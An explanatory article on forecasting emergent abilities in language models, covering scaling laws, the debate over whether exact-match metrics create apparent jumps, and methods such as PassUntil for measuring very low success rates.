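# Predicting sharp capability thresholds in AI from scaling trends alone

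## What a capability threshold is and what it would mean to predict one

A capability threshold is a level of scale, or of prediction error, at which an AI model's performance on some task rises steeply from near chance. The term is used mostly in research on large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Between 2020 and 2022, researchers who compared small and large versions of these models noticed that a few skills, such as three-digit addition, were nearly absent in the small versions but present in the largest. Meanwhile, the models' average error at predicting text had fallen along a smooth curve that was easy to extrapolate. Researchers still disagree about how well the same kind of extrapolation can predict a threshold from only a model's size, training budget and test results.

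### Models, training and tests

A language model is a neural network, a large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters. GPT-3, which OpenAI published in 2020, has 175 billion of them. The model takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a fragment of one. The parameters start out random. During training, an algorithm runs real text through the network and slightly adjusts each parameter to make the token that actually came next more probable. As CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, explains, programmers choose the learning procedure and discover afterwards what the finished network can do. They don't write the rules of grammar or addition into it.

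In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token over hundreds of billions or trillions of tokens. Later training adapts the model, for instance to follow instructions or to solve problems in mathematics and programming. According to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, an account of the international scientific report of that name, improvements in capability increasingly come from this later stage. Most scaling formulas, however, describe only pretraining.

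Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that a training run uses, measured in FLOPs. For a standard model with N parameters and D training tokens, it is roughly 6ND. For each token, each parameter takes part in two operations in the forward pass, a multiplication and an addition, and four in the backward pass, which calculates how to adjust the parameters.

A pretrained model can attempt almost any task that someone can phrase as text to continue. Stanford HAI's *Examining Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2022) gives the example of typing "The Swahili translation of 'artificial intelligence' is" and letting the model continue. In few-shot prompting, the user puts a few solved examples before the new problem. A benchmark is a fixed set of such problems together with a metric, the rule that turns the model's outputs into a score. Researchers call these tests downstream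 tasks to distinguish them from next-token prediction. Chance performance is 25% on a multiple-choice test with four options and close to zero when the model has to write out a number.

### Loss and perplexity

Suppose a model gave probability p to the token that in fact came next. Its loss on that token is −ln p, which is zero for a certain and correct prediction and grows without limit as p shrinks. The average over held-out text, before any later training, is the pretraining loss L. Perplexity is the same quantity on another scale:

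perplexity = e^L, and L = ln(perplexity)

A model with a perplexity of 8 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens, and its loss is ln 8, or about 2.08. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) reports perplexities on a set of Wikipedia articles for two DeepMind models: 7.75 for Gopher and 7.16 for the newer Chinchilla. The corresponding losses, 2.05 and 1.97, differ by only 0.08, but the models scored 60.0% and 67.6% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 school and professional subjects. Perplexities are comparable only when measured on the same text and in the same units, and even then differences in training data complicate the comparison.

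### A scaling law, with numbers

A scaling law is a fitted formula that gives loss or performance as a function of parameters, data or compute. Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models, from 70 million to 16 billion parameters, and fitted this one, now usually called the Chinchilla law:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, because text is partly unpredictable. A/N^a is the extra loss from having only N parameters, and B/D^b is the extra loss from training on only D tokens. The exponents a and b determine how quickly these extra losses shrink as N and D grow.

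The constants published in 2022 are unreliable for calculations. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) reconstructed 240 of the data points from a published figure. They found that the original optimiser had stopped too early and that rounding one exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28 shifted the data term by about 13% at typical dataset sizes. Their own fit gives E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, a = 0.3478, B = 2085.43 and b = 0.3658. Applying this fit to three models gives the following results.

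| Model | Parameters (N) | Tokens (D) | A/N^a | B/D^b | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A small model | 1 billion | 20 billion | 0.36 | 0.36 | 2.53 |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.05 | 0.13 | 2.00 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.08 | 0.08 | 1.97 |

Gopher and Chinchilla took about the same compute to train, but the formula predicts a lower loss for Chinchilla, which is a quarter of Gopher's size, because Gopher was trained on too little data. Hoffmann and colleagues found the same thing when they trained Chinchilla and tested the two side by side. (The 1.97 in the table is for the developers' own training mixture, so its agreement with the Wikipedia figure above is a coincidence.) Both models are much larger than those used to fit the formula, so this is a useful extrapolation. The formula also shows that loss falls slowly with scale. With these exponents, halving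 the parameter penalty takes about seven times as many parameters, and halving the data penalty takes about seven times as much data.

*Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) shows that because the two exponents are nearly equal, the best ratio of tokens to parameters hardly changes with the compute budget. It stays at around 20. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that many developers now exceed that ratio on purpose to get a small model that is cheap to run.

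Even for loss, "predictable" needs some qualification. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) tested the Chinchilla formula on runs larger than those used to fit it, and the errors grew as the gap in compute widened. Loss still has a curve to extend, but individual skills often had none, and the Chinchilla formula has no term for them.

### The abilities that surprised people in 2022

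*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, February 2022) reports that loss over a broad body of text fell so regularly with scale that companies could plan investments around it, while particular abilities appeared without warning. On three-digit addition, versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters were right less than 1% of the time, the 13-billion version 8%, and the 175-billion version 80%. Gopher's smaller versions scored under 30% on MMLU, and the full model scored 60%. The paper's third case is weaker. A family of Google models wrote correct programs 6% of the time at 68 billion parameters and 13% at 138 billion, so a low rate roughly doubled when size doubled, though it had barely changed over the previous two orders of magnitude.

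Ganguli and colleagues compare this to weather and seasons, because daily temperatures vary far more than seasonal averages do. An average can easily hide a jump. Suppose that one token in ten thousand is the answer to a sum, and that the loss on those tokens drops from 3 to 0.1 as the model learns to add. This lowers the overall loss by about 0.0003, which is too little to notice on a scaling plot.

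Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) gave the phenomenon its usual name in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They call an ability "emergent" if larger models have it and smaller ones lack it. CSET points out that this definition omits two properties that the rest of the paper stresses, that the ability appears suddenly and that it could not have been predicted by extrapolating from the smaller models. The second is essential to the term as it is used here. Wei and colleagues also borrowed the phrase "phase transition" from physics to describe the shape of the curve.

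"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" lists the scale at which each ability appeared. GPT-3 could do three-digit addition and subtraction at 13 billion parameters and 2.3 × 10^22 training FLOPs. On MMLU, models trained with about 10^22 FLOPs did no better than guessing, while models trained with 3 to 5 × 10^23 did much better. On Word in Context, which tests whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, GPT-3 and Chinchilla stayed at chance even at their largest sizes. GPT-3's developers suspected that the architecture or the training objective was the cause. Google's PaLM, which had the same general design, later scored above chance with 540 billion parameters and 2.5 × 10^24 FLOPs, so the flat results from smaller models had not shown a permanent limit.

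These jumps may have been less sudden than the plots suggest, because the tested models were so far apart in scale. GPT-3 had no version between 13 and 175 billion parameters, a 14-fold gap in compute. The corresponding gap was 43-fold for Gopher and 66-fold for Chinchilla. A score that rose gradually across the whole gap would have produced the same plot.

BIG-bench, a collection of 204 tasks by 450 contributors, had tried in the same year to measure how suddenly scores rise, using two formulas that *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) restates. Both put a task's scores in order of model size and use the total rise, which is the highest score minus the lowest, with a minus sign if the smaller model had the higher score. "Linearity" is the total rise divided by the root mean square of the steps between neighbouring models. "Breakthroughness" is the total rise divided by the square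 root of the median squared step, which a single very large step barely affects. With four models and an even climb, both measures equal 3. With scores of 5, 10, 20 and 90%, an example from *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025), linearity is 2.1 and breakthroughness is 8.5.

The measure is fragile when there are few models. If nobody had trained the model that scored 20%, breakthroughness in this example would drop from 8.5 to 1.5, even though the ability would be the same.

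*Artificial Scientific Discovery* (2024), whose author contributed to BIG-bench, reports that the benchmark's tasks improved gradually when they depended on knowledge or memorisation, and that breakthroughs occurred in tasks with several steps or brittle metrics. The point about metrics anticipates the later claim that the scoring rule creates the jump. Wei and colleagues sorted the tasks by eye. They judged 25 tasks emergent with GPT-3 or Google's LaMDA, another 42 emergent only with PaLM, and about 45 flat, with no model above chance. They saw no clear trend in which types of task jumped, and the share that jumped was relatively low for arithmetic, the textbook example.

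According to the figure in Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities Risks and Safeguards*, the largest training runs of 2025 probably passed 10^26 FLOPs, which is forty times the compute used to train PaLM. Three-digit addition is no longer at the frontier of AI capability, but the forecasting problem remains. In *Hinted Scaling Laws*, van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026) studied a recent family of models trained with 3 × 10^18 to 10^23 FLOPs. The largest model reached 25.9% on GSM8K, a benchmark of school word problems, but scores stayed near zero, at the noise floor, until 10^22 FLOPs and so gave no trend to extend.

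### Five questions inside the word "prediction"

Someone who claims that jumps are predictable, or that they are not, may have any of five things in mind.

- Will a jump come at all? Word in Context looked hopeless until PaLM. Wei and colleagues allow that other abilities may never appear, for instance where a task lies far outside the training data.
- At what scale will it come? The answer is not a constant of nature. PaLM's 62-billion-parameter version beat chance on 14 BIG-bench tasks where GPT-3 and LaMDA, both more than twice its size, did not. Better data may have been the reason, or differences in architecture.
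- How steep will it be? A rise spread over a hundredfold increase in compute leaves time to react, and one that takes a doubling may not.
- How high will the score go? An ability can appear and then level off far below usefulness.
- In which ability will it happen? The other four questions presuppose that somebody already has a test for the skill. Ganguli and colleagues stress that users can type anything into a language model, so that whole areas of competence may stay unknown until an input happens to call on them.

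Success on one of these implies little about the rest. A forecaster might know that performance will jump at the next scale on some of the tasks where it has been flat, as it did on 42 BIG-bench tasks with PaLM, without knowing which tasks. A good fit for a single benchmark can show at what scale performance on it will jump and how high, but gives no information about untested skills.

A prediction of a jump has to come from models below it, with the method fixed beforehand, because a curve drawn through points on both sides only describes the jump. CSET raises this objection to the smoother metrics that researchers proposed in 2023, which they devised after the jumps were known.

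### What an outside observer may use

Predicting a threshold "without knowing the mechanism" means predicting it without knowing what internal structure or process in the model produces the ability. Observers can still use the number of parameters, the tokens and compute, the pretraining loss, and scores on any test under any metric. They can use the probabilities that the model gives to right and wrong answers, since these are outputs, and knowledge of the task itself, such as the number of digits in an answer. They can also train the same model several times from different random starting points to see how much the results vary, or make a test gradually easier, which is how van Adrichem and colleagues obtain usable scores from weak models. The aggregate trend is the relation between scale, loss and scores in these data.

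The observer may not examine the network's internals by reading its parameters, recording the activity of its units, or searching for the circuit that carries the tens digit in a sum.

Berti and colleagues side with David Krakauer, John Krakauer and Melanie Mitchell, who argued in 2025 that no accuracy curve, smooth or abrupt, can settle whether an ability is emergent in the sense used in physics and biology. They think that requires finding a simpler internal description of the network that explains the behaviour. This may well be right about explanation, but forecasts from the outside can still work, because a regularity can support a good forecast before anyone understands it. For example, developers spent large sums relying on a power law fitted to loss curves while the reasons for its form were still a matter of theory.

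### Three horizontal axes

Plots of sudden improvement look alike even when their horizontal axes measure different things, and people often cite evidence about one axis in arguments about another.

The 2022 examples compare separate, fully trained models, plotted against parameters, compute or sometimes loss. Wei and colleagues obtained similar shapes with parameters and with compute, because most developers at the time increased the two together. The choice of axis matters more when they don't increase together. Chinchilla has a quarter of Gopher's parameters but used about the same training compute, so the two models are close together on a compute axis and far apart on a parameter axis.

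A second kind of plot has training steps within one run on its axis, and each point is a checkpoint, a copy of the model saved during training. Xia, Artetxe and colleagues (2022), in *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales*, combined this axis with the first by following checkpoints of six models, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, that Meta had trained on the same data. A skill can jump within each run without jumping across finished models. If every model in a family acquires the skill abruptly halfway through training, the finished models will all have it, and a plot of their scores against size may show nothing unusual. A checkpoint also isn't equivalent to a shorter finished run. Developers lower the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the model, towards the end of training. Hoffmann and colleagues point out that a checkpoint taken before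 that has a higher loss than a model whose whole schedule was planned for the same number of tokens. In a footnote, Ganguli and colleagues distinguish their own examples, which occur between models, from "grokking", sudden learning late in the training of a single model, which other researchers had seen in small models on algorithmic tasks.

The third axis is calendar time, the one that matters to governments and the public. In 2021, 73 competitive forecasters estimated the best MMLU score that any model would reach by given dates. Their averages were 57.1% for June 2022 and 63.4% for June 2023. Chinchilla scored 67.6% in March 2022, already above the forecast for June 2023. This miss is weak evidence about whether MMLU scores can be predicted from scale, because the forecasters also had to guess how much compute companies would buy and when somebody would discover that existing models had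 been trained on too little data for their size.

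## How the choice of metric can make steady improvement look sudden

The vertical axis of a scaling plot shows a score, and whoever designs the test decides how to calculate it. Many of the jumps that researchers reported in 2022 came from tests that give an answer full marks or none. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that this kind of scoring had produced the jumps, while the models were improving steadily. Wei and colleagues had already warned that exact matching of long answers "may disguise compounding incremental improvements as emergence". Schaeffer and colleagues expressed this idea as a formula and tested its predictions.

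### From loss per token to exact match

Suppose that a model's loss on the tokens of an answer, L, falls smoothly as models grow. Since loss is −ln p, the probability of a correct token is

p = e^(−L)

An exact-match metric gives 1 if every token of the answer is right and 0 otherwise. If the answer has K tokens, and the model's chance of getting each one right is the same and independent of the others, then

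exact match ≈ p^K = e^(−KL)

Token edit distance gives partial credit by counting the tokens someone would have to add, delete or replace to correct the answer. Its expected value is K(1 − p) if we ignore additions and deletions. For a ten-token answer, the two metrics compare as follows.

| Loss per token | Chance that a token is right | Exact match | Expected wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 50% | 0.1% | 5.0 |
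| 0.35 | 70% | 3% | 3.0 |
| 0.175 | 84% | 17% | 1.6 |
| 0.0875 | 92% | 42% | 0.8 |

The loss halves from each row to the next, as it would under a power law if each model were larger than the last by the same factor. The number of wrong tokens falls steadily from the start, but exact match is only 0.1% in the first row and 3% in the second. On a test of 100 questions, the first model would probably get nothing right. Someone who saw only those two scores would be unlikely to guess that exact match would reach 42% two rows later. The formula makes it possible to calculate this, because halving the loss takes the square root of the exact-match score: √0.030 is about 0.17, and √0.174 is about 0.42.

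In the plots that Schaeffer and colleagues drew from this formula, only long answers show a sudden jump. But exact match depends only on the product KL, so an answer twice as long needs half the loss for the same score. If loss follows a power law, the curve for long answers has the same shape on a logarithmic axis as the curve for short ones and lies further to the right. Going from 10% to 90% takes a 22-fold fall in loss in both cases. Short answers look gradual because the flat part of their curve is at model sizes too small to be plotted.

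Multiple-choice tests can make steady improvement look sudden because their grading has a threshold. BIG-bench's Multiple Choice Grade is 1 if the model gives its highest probability to the correct option, and 0 otherwise. On a question with two options, a rise in that probability from 49% to 51% moves the grade from 0 to 1. The Brier score, here the squared difference between 1 and the probability of the correct option, moves only from 0.26 to 0.24. Barak (2023), in *Emergent abilities and grokking*, compares this to an athlete training to clear a one-metre hurdle. The height of the jump grows continuously, but the chance of clearing the hurdle rises sharply as that height nears one metre.

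*From Approximation to Emergence*, a 2026 work on the theory of deep learning, puts the same idea in general terms by treating the reported score at scale s as the probability that a continuous quantity Z_s exceeds a threshold τ. Whether the score rises sharply depends on how much Z_s varies between questions. If some questions are far harder than others, they cross the threshold at very different scales, and the benchmark score climbs gradually even though each question flips from wrong to right. The benchmark score jumps only if many questions flip at about the same scale.

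### Rescored sums, a survey of metrics and jumps made on purpose

Schaeffer and colleagues first tested their account on arithmetic, using the four sizes of GPT-3 then publicly available from OpenAI, with 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. The models multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit numbers after seeing two solved examples. On answers of four or five digits, exact match rose abruptly with model size, but improvement looked smooth when the researchers scored the same outputs by token edit distance. With longer answers, exact match fell roughly geometrically and edit distance rose roughly in proportion to length, as the formulas predict. When the researchers added more test questions, even the smallest model scored above chance on exact match.

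Because the outputs stayed the same, only the metric can explain the difference between the two sets of curves. The evidence that the edit-distance curves are smooth is weaker, because it consists of four points, with a 26-fold gap in model size between the last two. Berti and colleagues also see irregularities in these curves, and object that Schaeffer and colleagues compared their formula with the data only by eye, without error bounds or a statistical test.

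For their second test, Schaeffer and colleagues surveyed BIG-bench, calculating the breakthroughness measure for every combination of task, metric and model family. Possible emergent abilities appeared under at most five of the 39 metrics that the benchmark's contributors preferred. In a list that Jason Wei had labelled by hand, emergent abilities appeared under four metrics, and two of these, exact string match and Multiple Choice Grade, accounted for more than 92% of the cases. When the researchers used the Brier score to rescore tasks on which the LaMDA models' performance had jumped under Multiple Choice Grade, the jumps disappeared.

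Berti and colleagues find the survey's cut-off too strict, because it counted a combination of task, metric and model family as emergent only if its breakthroughness exceeded 100. They would also consider values between 20 and 100. They add that the LaMDA comparison covered only three tasks, one of which had shown no jump under the original metric either. The finding that 92% of jumps appeared under exact match or multiple choice is also hard to interpret without a base rate. If BIG-bench scored most of its tasks by those two metrics, most jumps would appear under them whatever their cause. Schaeffer and colleagues partly answer this by pointing out that the benchmark often scored one task under several metrics and the others showed no jump. They also suspect that some jumps were chance findings. At least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics and about 10 model families make some 88,000 combinations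 to search, though their paper gives a million.

For the third test, they deliberately produced jumps in image models, where as far as they knew nobody had reported any. They trained autoencoders, networks that compress an image and then reconstruct it, on a collection of small photographs. The average error fell smoothly as the networks got larger. But when they counted only the images whose error was below a fixed cut-off, the ability to reconstruct images seemed to appear suddenly in the larger networks. They got a similar curve for networks that read handwritten digits when they gave credit only if a network classified every digit in a group correctly. Scores also jumped for networks that classified handwritten characters from many alphabets when credit required three correct answers in a row.

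These experiments show that a metric alone can create a jump. They are weaker evidence about what happened in language models, because a harsh enough metric will produce a jump in almost anything that improves. Schaeffer and colleagues claim no more than this, writing that language models may well have emergent abilities and that some of the published examples appear to be mirages.

### Where the formula breaks down

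The derivation assumes that the loss falls smoothly, that errors are independent and that someone knows how long the answer is.

Scaling laws show a smooth fall only in the average loss over all text, while the formula uses the loss on the tokens of the answer. GPT-3's scores on three-digit addition suggest that the two can differ a lot. If exact match is e^(−KL), the rise from 8% to 80% means KL fell from 2.53 to 0.22, or about 11-fold, while parameters grew 13-fold. In the corrected Chinchilla fit, a 13-fold increase in parameters shrinks the parameter penalty only about 2.5-fold. At that rate of improvement, the larger model would have scored about 36%. All-or-nothing scoring can therefore explain much of this jump, but it explains all of it only if the loss on sums fell far faster than the loss on ordinary text. Some of the gap may come from how models produce answers. The formula assumes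 that a model picks each token at random according to its probabilities. If the model instead always outputs the most probable token, it will output a correct token with a probability of 51% every time, which can make the curve steeper.

In some tasks the loss itself drops suddenly. Barak describes networks that he and his co-authors trained to compute parity (whether the number of ones among certain bits is odd or even). During training, error and loss both fell abruptly. The only gradual progress was in the weights that the network gave to the relevant bits, which an observer can't see without looking inside the network.

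The second assumption is false, as Schaeffer and colleagues concede in a footnote, but for a single question this does little harm. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) contains the reason: under exact match one wrong token is final, so nothing that the model writes afterwards can change the score. Multiplying the probabilities of the correct tokens, each calculated with the correct earlier tokens in place, therefore gives the true chance of a perfect answer. (In most ordinary writing a wrong word can leave the meaning intact, and there the formula is too harsh.)

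A forecaster who wants to convert loss into accuracy needs the loss on each question, because the same average loss can produce very different accuracies. Suppose a model answers addition problems with ten-token answers, and its average loss is 0.35 per token. If all the problems are equally hard, exact match is 3%. If instead the model has a loss near zero on the half that involve no carrying and 0.7 on the rest, the average is still 0.35, but exact match is 50%.

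Errors are also uneven within an answer. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, argue that success depends mostly on a few key tokens, such as factual claims and logical connectives, and that the rest are easy once the context is clear. For n tokens, of which k are key, they propose

chance of success ≈ (1 − e_key)^k × (1 − e_non)^(n−k)

where e_key and e_non are the error rates of the two kinds of token. For a text of fixed length this changes little. A 100-token answer with a 1% error rate throughout is fully right 37% of the time. With nine key tokens that each go wrong 11% of the time and no other errors, the figure is 35%. At 1,000 tokens the two formulas come apart completely. The uniform error rate gives 0.004%, while the answer with nine key tokens still succeeds 35% of the time, provided that the longer text contains no further key decisions. Arbuzov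 and colleagues describe their model as a synthesis of other people's findings, and nobody has yet measured k and both error rates on one benchmark, so it can't supply a forecast today.

The answer length, K, is easy to state for a sum, but a program or a proof has many correct versions of different lengths, so K has no obvious value. Barak makes a related point about reasoning tasks, where success may require several simpler steps to go right together, and researchers often can't tell which steps those are until a model has solved the task. Changing K shifts the curve sideways along a logarithmic axis, so anyone who chooses K after seeing the jump can place the predicted jump where the real one happened.

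### When only the right answer counts

In *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, Wei accepts that many jumps look smooth under softer metrics but argues that they can still be important. A person who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38. Wei thinks that partial credit for 37 wouldn't help test whether a model can add, and that any rule for awarding it would be arbitrary.

The science magazine Nautilus illustrates the case for partial credit with the sum 100 + 278, for which 376 seems a much better answer than −9.34. Token edit distance doesn't measure numerical closeness, however. Berti and colleagues give the example of 4237 + 5487 = 9724. The answer 2724 is off by 7,000 but has only one wrong digit, while 9699 is off by only 25 but has three. If each digit is a token, edit distance rates 2724 as the better answer.

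Wei's argument is less conclusive than it may seem, because how much a jump matters is a separate question from whether anyone could have predicted it. A model may be useless if it gets nine steps of a ten-step task right, but valuable or dangerous if it gets all ten right. The threshold is real for people affected by the model, even if it results only from multiplying the probabilities of getting each step right. In that case, it may also be possible to calculate in advance where the threshold lies.

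Havlík (2025), in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, objects to the whole debate over metrics on philosophical grounds. He holds that emergence is what many simple units do together, which nobody can derive from the units' individual behaviour. But a collective property of this kind can still change smoothly, as gas pressure does, so his view leaves open whether abilities arrive suddenly.

### Jumps that survive a smoother metric

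If scoring were the whole explanation, there would be no jump in the loss or the probabilities. Wei and colleagues had already checked the loss in 2022 for six BIG-bench tasks on which LaMDA's score jumped. Up to about 10^22 training FLOPs, the models scored close to chance, but their loss on the correct answers was already improving, which supports Schaeffer and colleagues. On the three tasks with written answers, however, the loss curve also had an "elbow", where it suddenly turned downwards, at the scale where the score took off. Wei later singled out one of these tasks, transcribing text into the phonetic alphabet used in dictionaries, because the kink in its loss breaks the earlier trend. This is a direct problem for the p^K argument, which assumes that loss falls smoothly.

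The other three tasks were multiple-choice, and their steady improvement in loss was partly misleading. Among the smaller models, the average log-probabilities of the right and wrong options rose together. Larger models gave fewer extreme probabilities, which improves the loss without making a model better at identifying the right option. The two averages separated only at the scale where accuracy rose. A smooth metric can thus improve for reasons that have little to do with the skill. Schaeffer and other co-authors examined this difficulty with multiple-choice tests in 2024.

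Wei and colleagues also plotted three tasks under every metric that BIG-bench offered, including several that give partial credit, and found the same jump each time. Some of those metrics are poor evidence because they can jump even when a model improves steadily. BLEU, a standard score for translations, compares runs of one, two, three and four consecutive words with a reference text and takes the geometric mean of the results, so a single zero makes the whole score zero. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that even a perfect copy of the text "hello there general" scores zero, because three words contain no run of four. Berti and colleagues cite a jump in French-to-English translation as evidence from a continuous metric, but the researcher who found it used BLEU, so it has the same weakness.

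Experiments that track loss provide better evidence that some jumps are not caused by the choice of metric. Berti and colleagues describe work by Gu and others (2025), who mixed invented biographies into a large amount of web text and measured how many of the facts a model learned. Learning began abruptly at a certain model size, and also at a certain share of biographies in the mixture. Both transitions were visible in the loss on held-out text. Du and others (2024) also found thresholds that persisted under two continuous metrics. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that several continuous measures, including word length and range of vocabulary, changed abruptly at the same point, which would be unlikely if each jump came from its own scoring rule.

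According to Berti and colleagues, Sun and Wang (2025) analysed the results of 1,186 models on six benchmarks and of 4,569 models on six harder ones, and found no sharp transition in any of the twelve curves as model size increased. Some curves were wavy or U-shaped, and a few declined among the largest models. But the models came from many developers and differed in their training data and methods. If each family of models jumps at a different size, a curve through all of them will rise gradually. The study is good evidence that the number of parameters is a poor predictor of when an arbitrary model will acquire a skill, and weaker evidence that no family of models jumps.

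*From Approximation to Emergence* lists practical checks for telling real jumps from artefacts. They include replacing exact match with a continuous score, separating questions by difficulty, varying the prompts and removing solved examples from them.

### A smooth metric chosen in advance

A researcher who already knows where a jump occurs can probably find one metric among dozens that makes it disappear, but this doesn't help predict jumps in advance. Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, told Nautilus that Schaeffer and colleagues hadn't explained how to predict which metrics would show an abrupt improvement, or when. "So in that sense, these abilities are still unpredictable," she said. Wei reports that his group's loss curves improved early but didn't allow them to predict where accuracy would rise sharply.

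The defence is that forecasters can choose the metric in advance. The Brier score dates from 1950, and language models are trained to maximise log-probability. A forecaster can pick either metric before the large model exists, measure it on small models, extend the trend, and convert the result into exact match. Schaeffer and colleagues recommend continuous metrics for forecasting for this reason. Wei agreed that a smooth metric would be very significant if it predicted the score people care about, but considered it an open question whether any does.

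The formula shows roughly how accurate the first step has to be. Suppose the forecast loss for a ten-token answer is 0.0875, which corresponds to 42% exact match. If the true loss is 20% higher or lower, the model will score 35% or 50%, which is a tolerable error. For a 100-token answer, the same 20% error in either direction gives scores from 0.003% to 0.09%, about a 30-fold range. Forecasts of where the threshold lies are less sensitive to errors in loss. If loss falls with the number of parameters as in the Chinchilla fit, a 20% error in loss shifts the model size at which exact match reaches 50% by a factor of about 1.7, however long the answer is. This assumes that the trend in loss continues without a kink like the one Wei found in phonetic transcription.

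### Scores have no natural unit

Whether a curve looks sharp or smooth depends on how its axes are scaled. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, compares AI scores with temperature. A degree Celsius is the same amount of warmth anywhere on the scale, so one rise in temperature can be twice as large as another. He argues that no measure of AI capability has this property. *AI benchmarking has a y axis problem* gives an example using FrontierMath, a set of 300 hard mathematics problems. A sudden gain of 20 percentage points could mean that a model had become much better at mathematics in general, or that it had acquired one skill that 60 similar problems required.

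Lewis uses results from METR, an organisation that tests AI models, to show how much the apparent size of an improvement depends on the unit. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task that the model completes half of the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. The time horizon was 293 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for the next version, Opus 4.6. In minutes, this one step was larger than all the progress from the first computers to Opus 4.5. But Lewis finds that doubling the time horizon corresponds to an increase of only about six percentage points in the share of METR's tasks that a model completes, so on that scale the same step was a gain of about eight points.

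Each side in the dispute over emergence has accused the other of choosing axes that favor its case. Berti and colleagues object that Schaeffer and colleagues plotted one set of accuracy curves on a logarithmic vertical axis, which makes a rise from under 10% to nearly 100% look gradual. Critics of Wei have said that the jumps he reports come from his logarithmic horizontal axis. He replies that a jump between 7 and 13 billion parameters is still visible on a linear axis, and that a logarithmic axis suits development, since developers make each model several times larger than the last.

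Rescaling an axis can make a steep rise look gentle, but it can't reveal a trend in a flat stretch. If five models all score exactly zero, their scores stay equal under any transformation of the axis. Token edit distance is more than a rescaling of exact match, because it uses information in the wrong answers that exact match discards. Rescaling also doesn't change where a threshold falls. A forecast that a model family will get half of all four-digit sums right at 50 billion parameters is true or false whatever axes the plot uses. A forecaster can make steepness just as checkable by stating it as the factor by which compute has to grow to raise the score from 10% to 90%.

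## Measuring success rates too low for an ordinary test to detect

Models that all score zero on a test may still differ in ability. A model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts will usually get none of a hundred questions right, and so will one that succeeds once in a million. Researchers can often tell such models apart by giving them many more attempts. In 2023, two groups measured small models' success rates this way and used them to forecast how well a larger model would write computer programs.

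### What a score of zero rules out

HumanEval is a set of 164 Python programming problems from OpenAI, and a computer grades each answer by running it against tests. Suppose that a model has a probability p of solving each problem and makes one attempt at each. It will solve none of them with probability (1 − p)^164. If p is 1%, this is 19%, so a score of zero would be unremarkable. The usual upper limit is the value of p at which a zero would occur only 5% of the time:

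(1 − p)^164 = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/164) ≈ 0.018

A model that solves 0 of 164 problems may therefore have a true success rate of up to about 1.8%, with 95% confidence. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, derive the same limit for small medical trials in which no patient has had a particular side effect. For n attempts, taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. Since ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small,

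p ≈ 3/n

This is the "rule of three". *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes its use in drug regulation, where companies must state a maximum risk for side effects that their trials never recorded. The limit on the average success rate still holds when some problems are harder than others, because for a given average, differences in difficulty make zero successes less likely.

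Suppose that four models of increasing size have true success rates of 0.01%, 1%, 10% and 32%, as happens when the loss on an answer halves from each model to the next. On HumanEval they would solve 0.02, 1.6, 16 and 52 problems on average. The hundredfold improvement between the first two would be almost invisible, and the later, proportionally smaller improvements would look like a sudden jump.

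A longer test would help, as it did when Schaeffer and colleagues added questions to their arithmetic test in 2023. But if a model answers each question correctly with probability p, the test needs about 3/p questions to have a 95% chance of showing at least one success. That is 30,000 questions for a model that succeeds 0.01% of the time, and nobody is likely to write 30,000 new programming problems for this purpose. It is easier to have the model attempt the same problems repeatedly, sampling its tokens according to their probabilities so that the answers differ.

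### PassUntil

*Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) turned this idea into a method called PassUntil. The model answers a question repeatedly, with each answer checked, until r answers are correct. If that takes K attempts, the estimated success rate is r/K. One success in 4,000 attempts, for example, gives 0.025%. Easy questions take few attempts, which leaves more computing time for hard ones. To avoid sampling forever, Hu and colleagues stopped after 10,000 attempts per question on HumanEval and 100,000 on other tasks.

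They set r to only 1 or 2, which saves time but makes r/K too high on average. With r = 1 and a true rate of 0.1%, the average estimate is about 0.7%, because a lucky early success gives a very high estimate. With r = 2 it is about 0.2%. The error is proportionally larger for lower rates, so it can make small models look better than they are and flatten the trend. Using (r − 1)/(K − 1) instead removes the bias but requires at least two successes.

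The next step is to fit a scaling law to the success rates. If the loss on every token of the answer falls towards zero as the same power of the number of parameters N, the exact-match formula becomes

success rate ≈ exp(−c/N^α)

where c depends on the length and difficulty of the answer, and α is the speed of improvement. Taking logarithms twice turns this into a straight line:

ln(−ln(success rate)) = ln c − α ln N

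A forecaster can fit the line to small models and extend it to a larger one.

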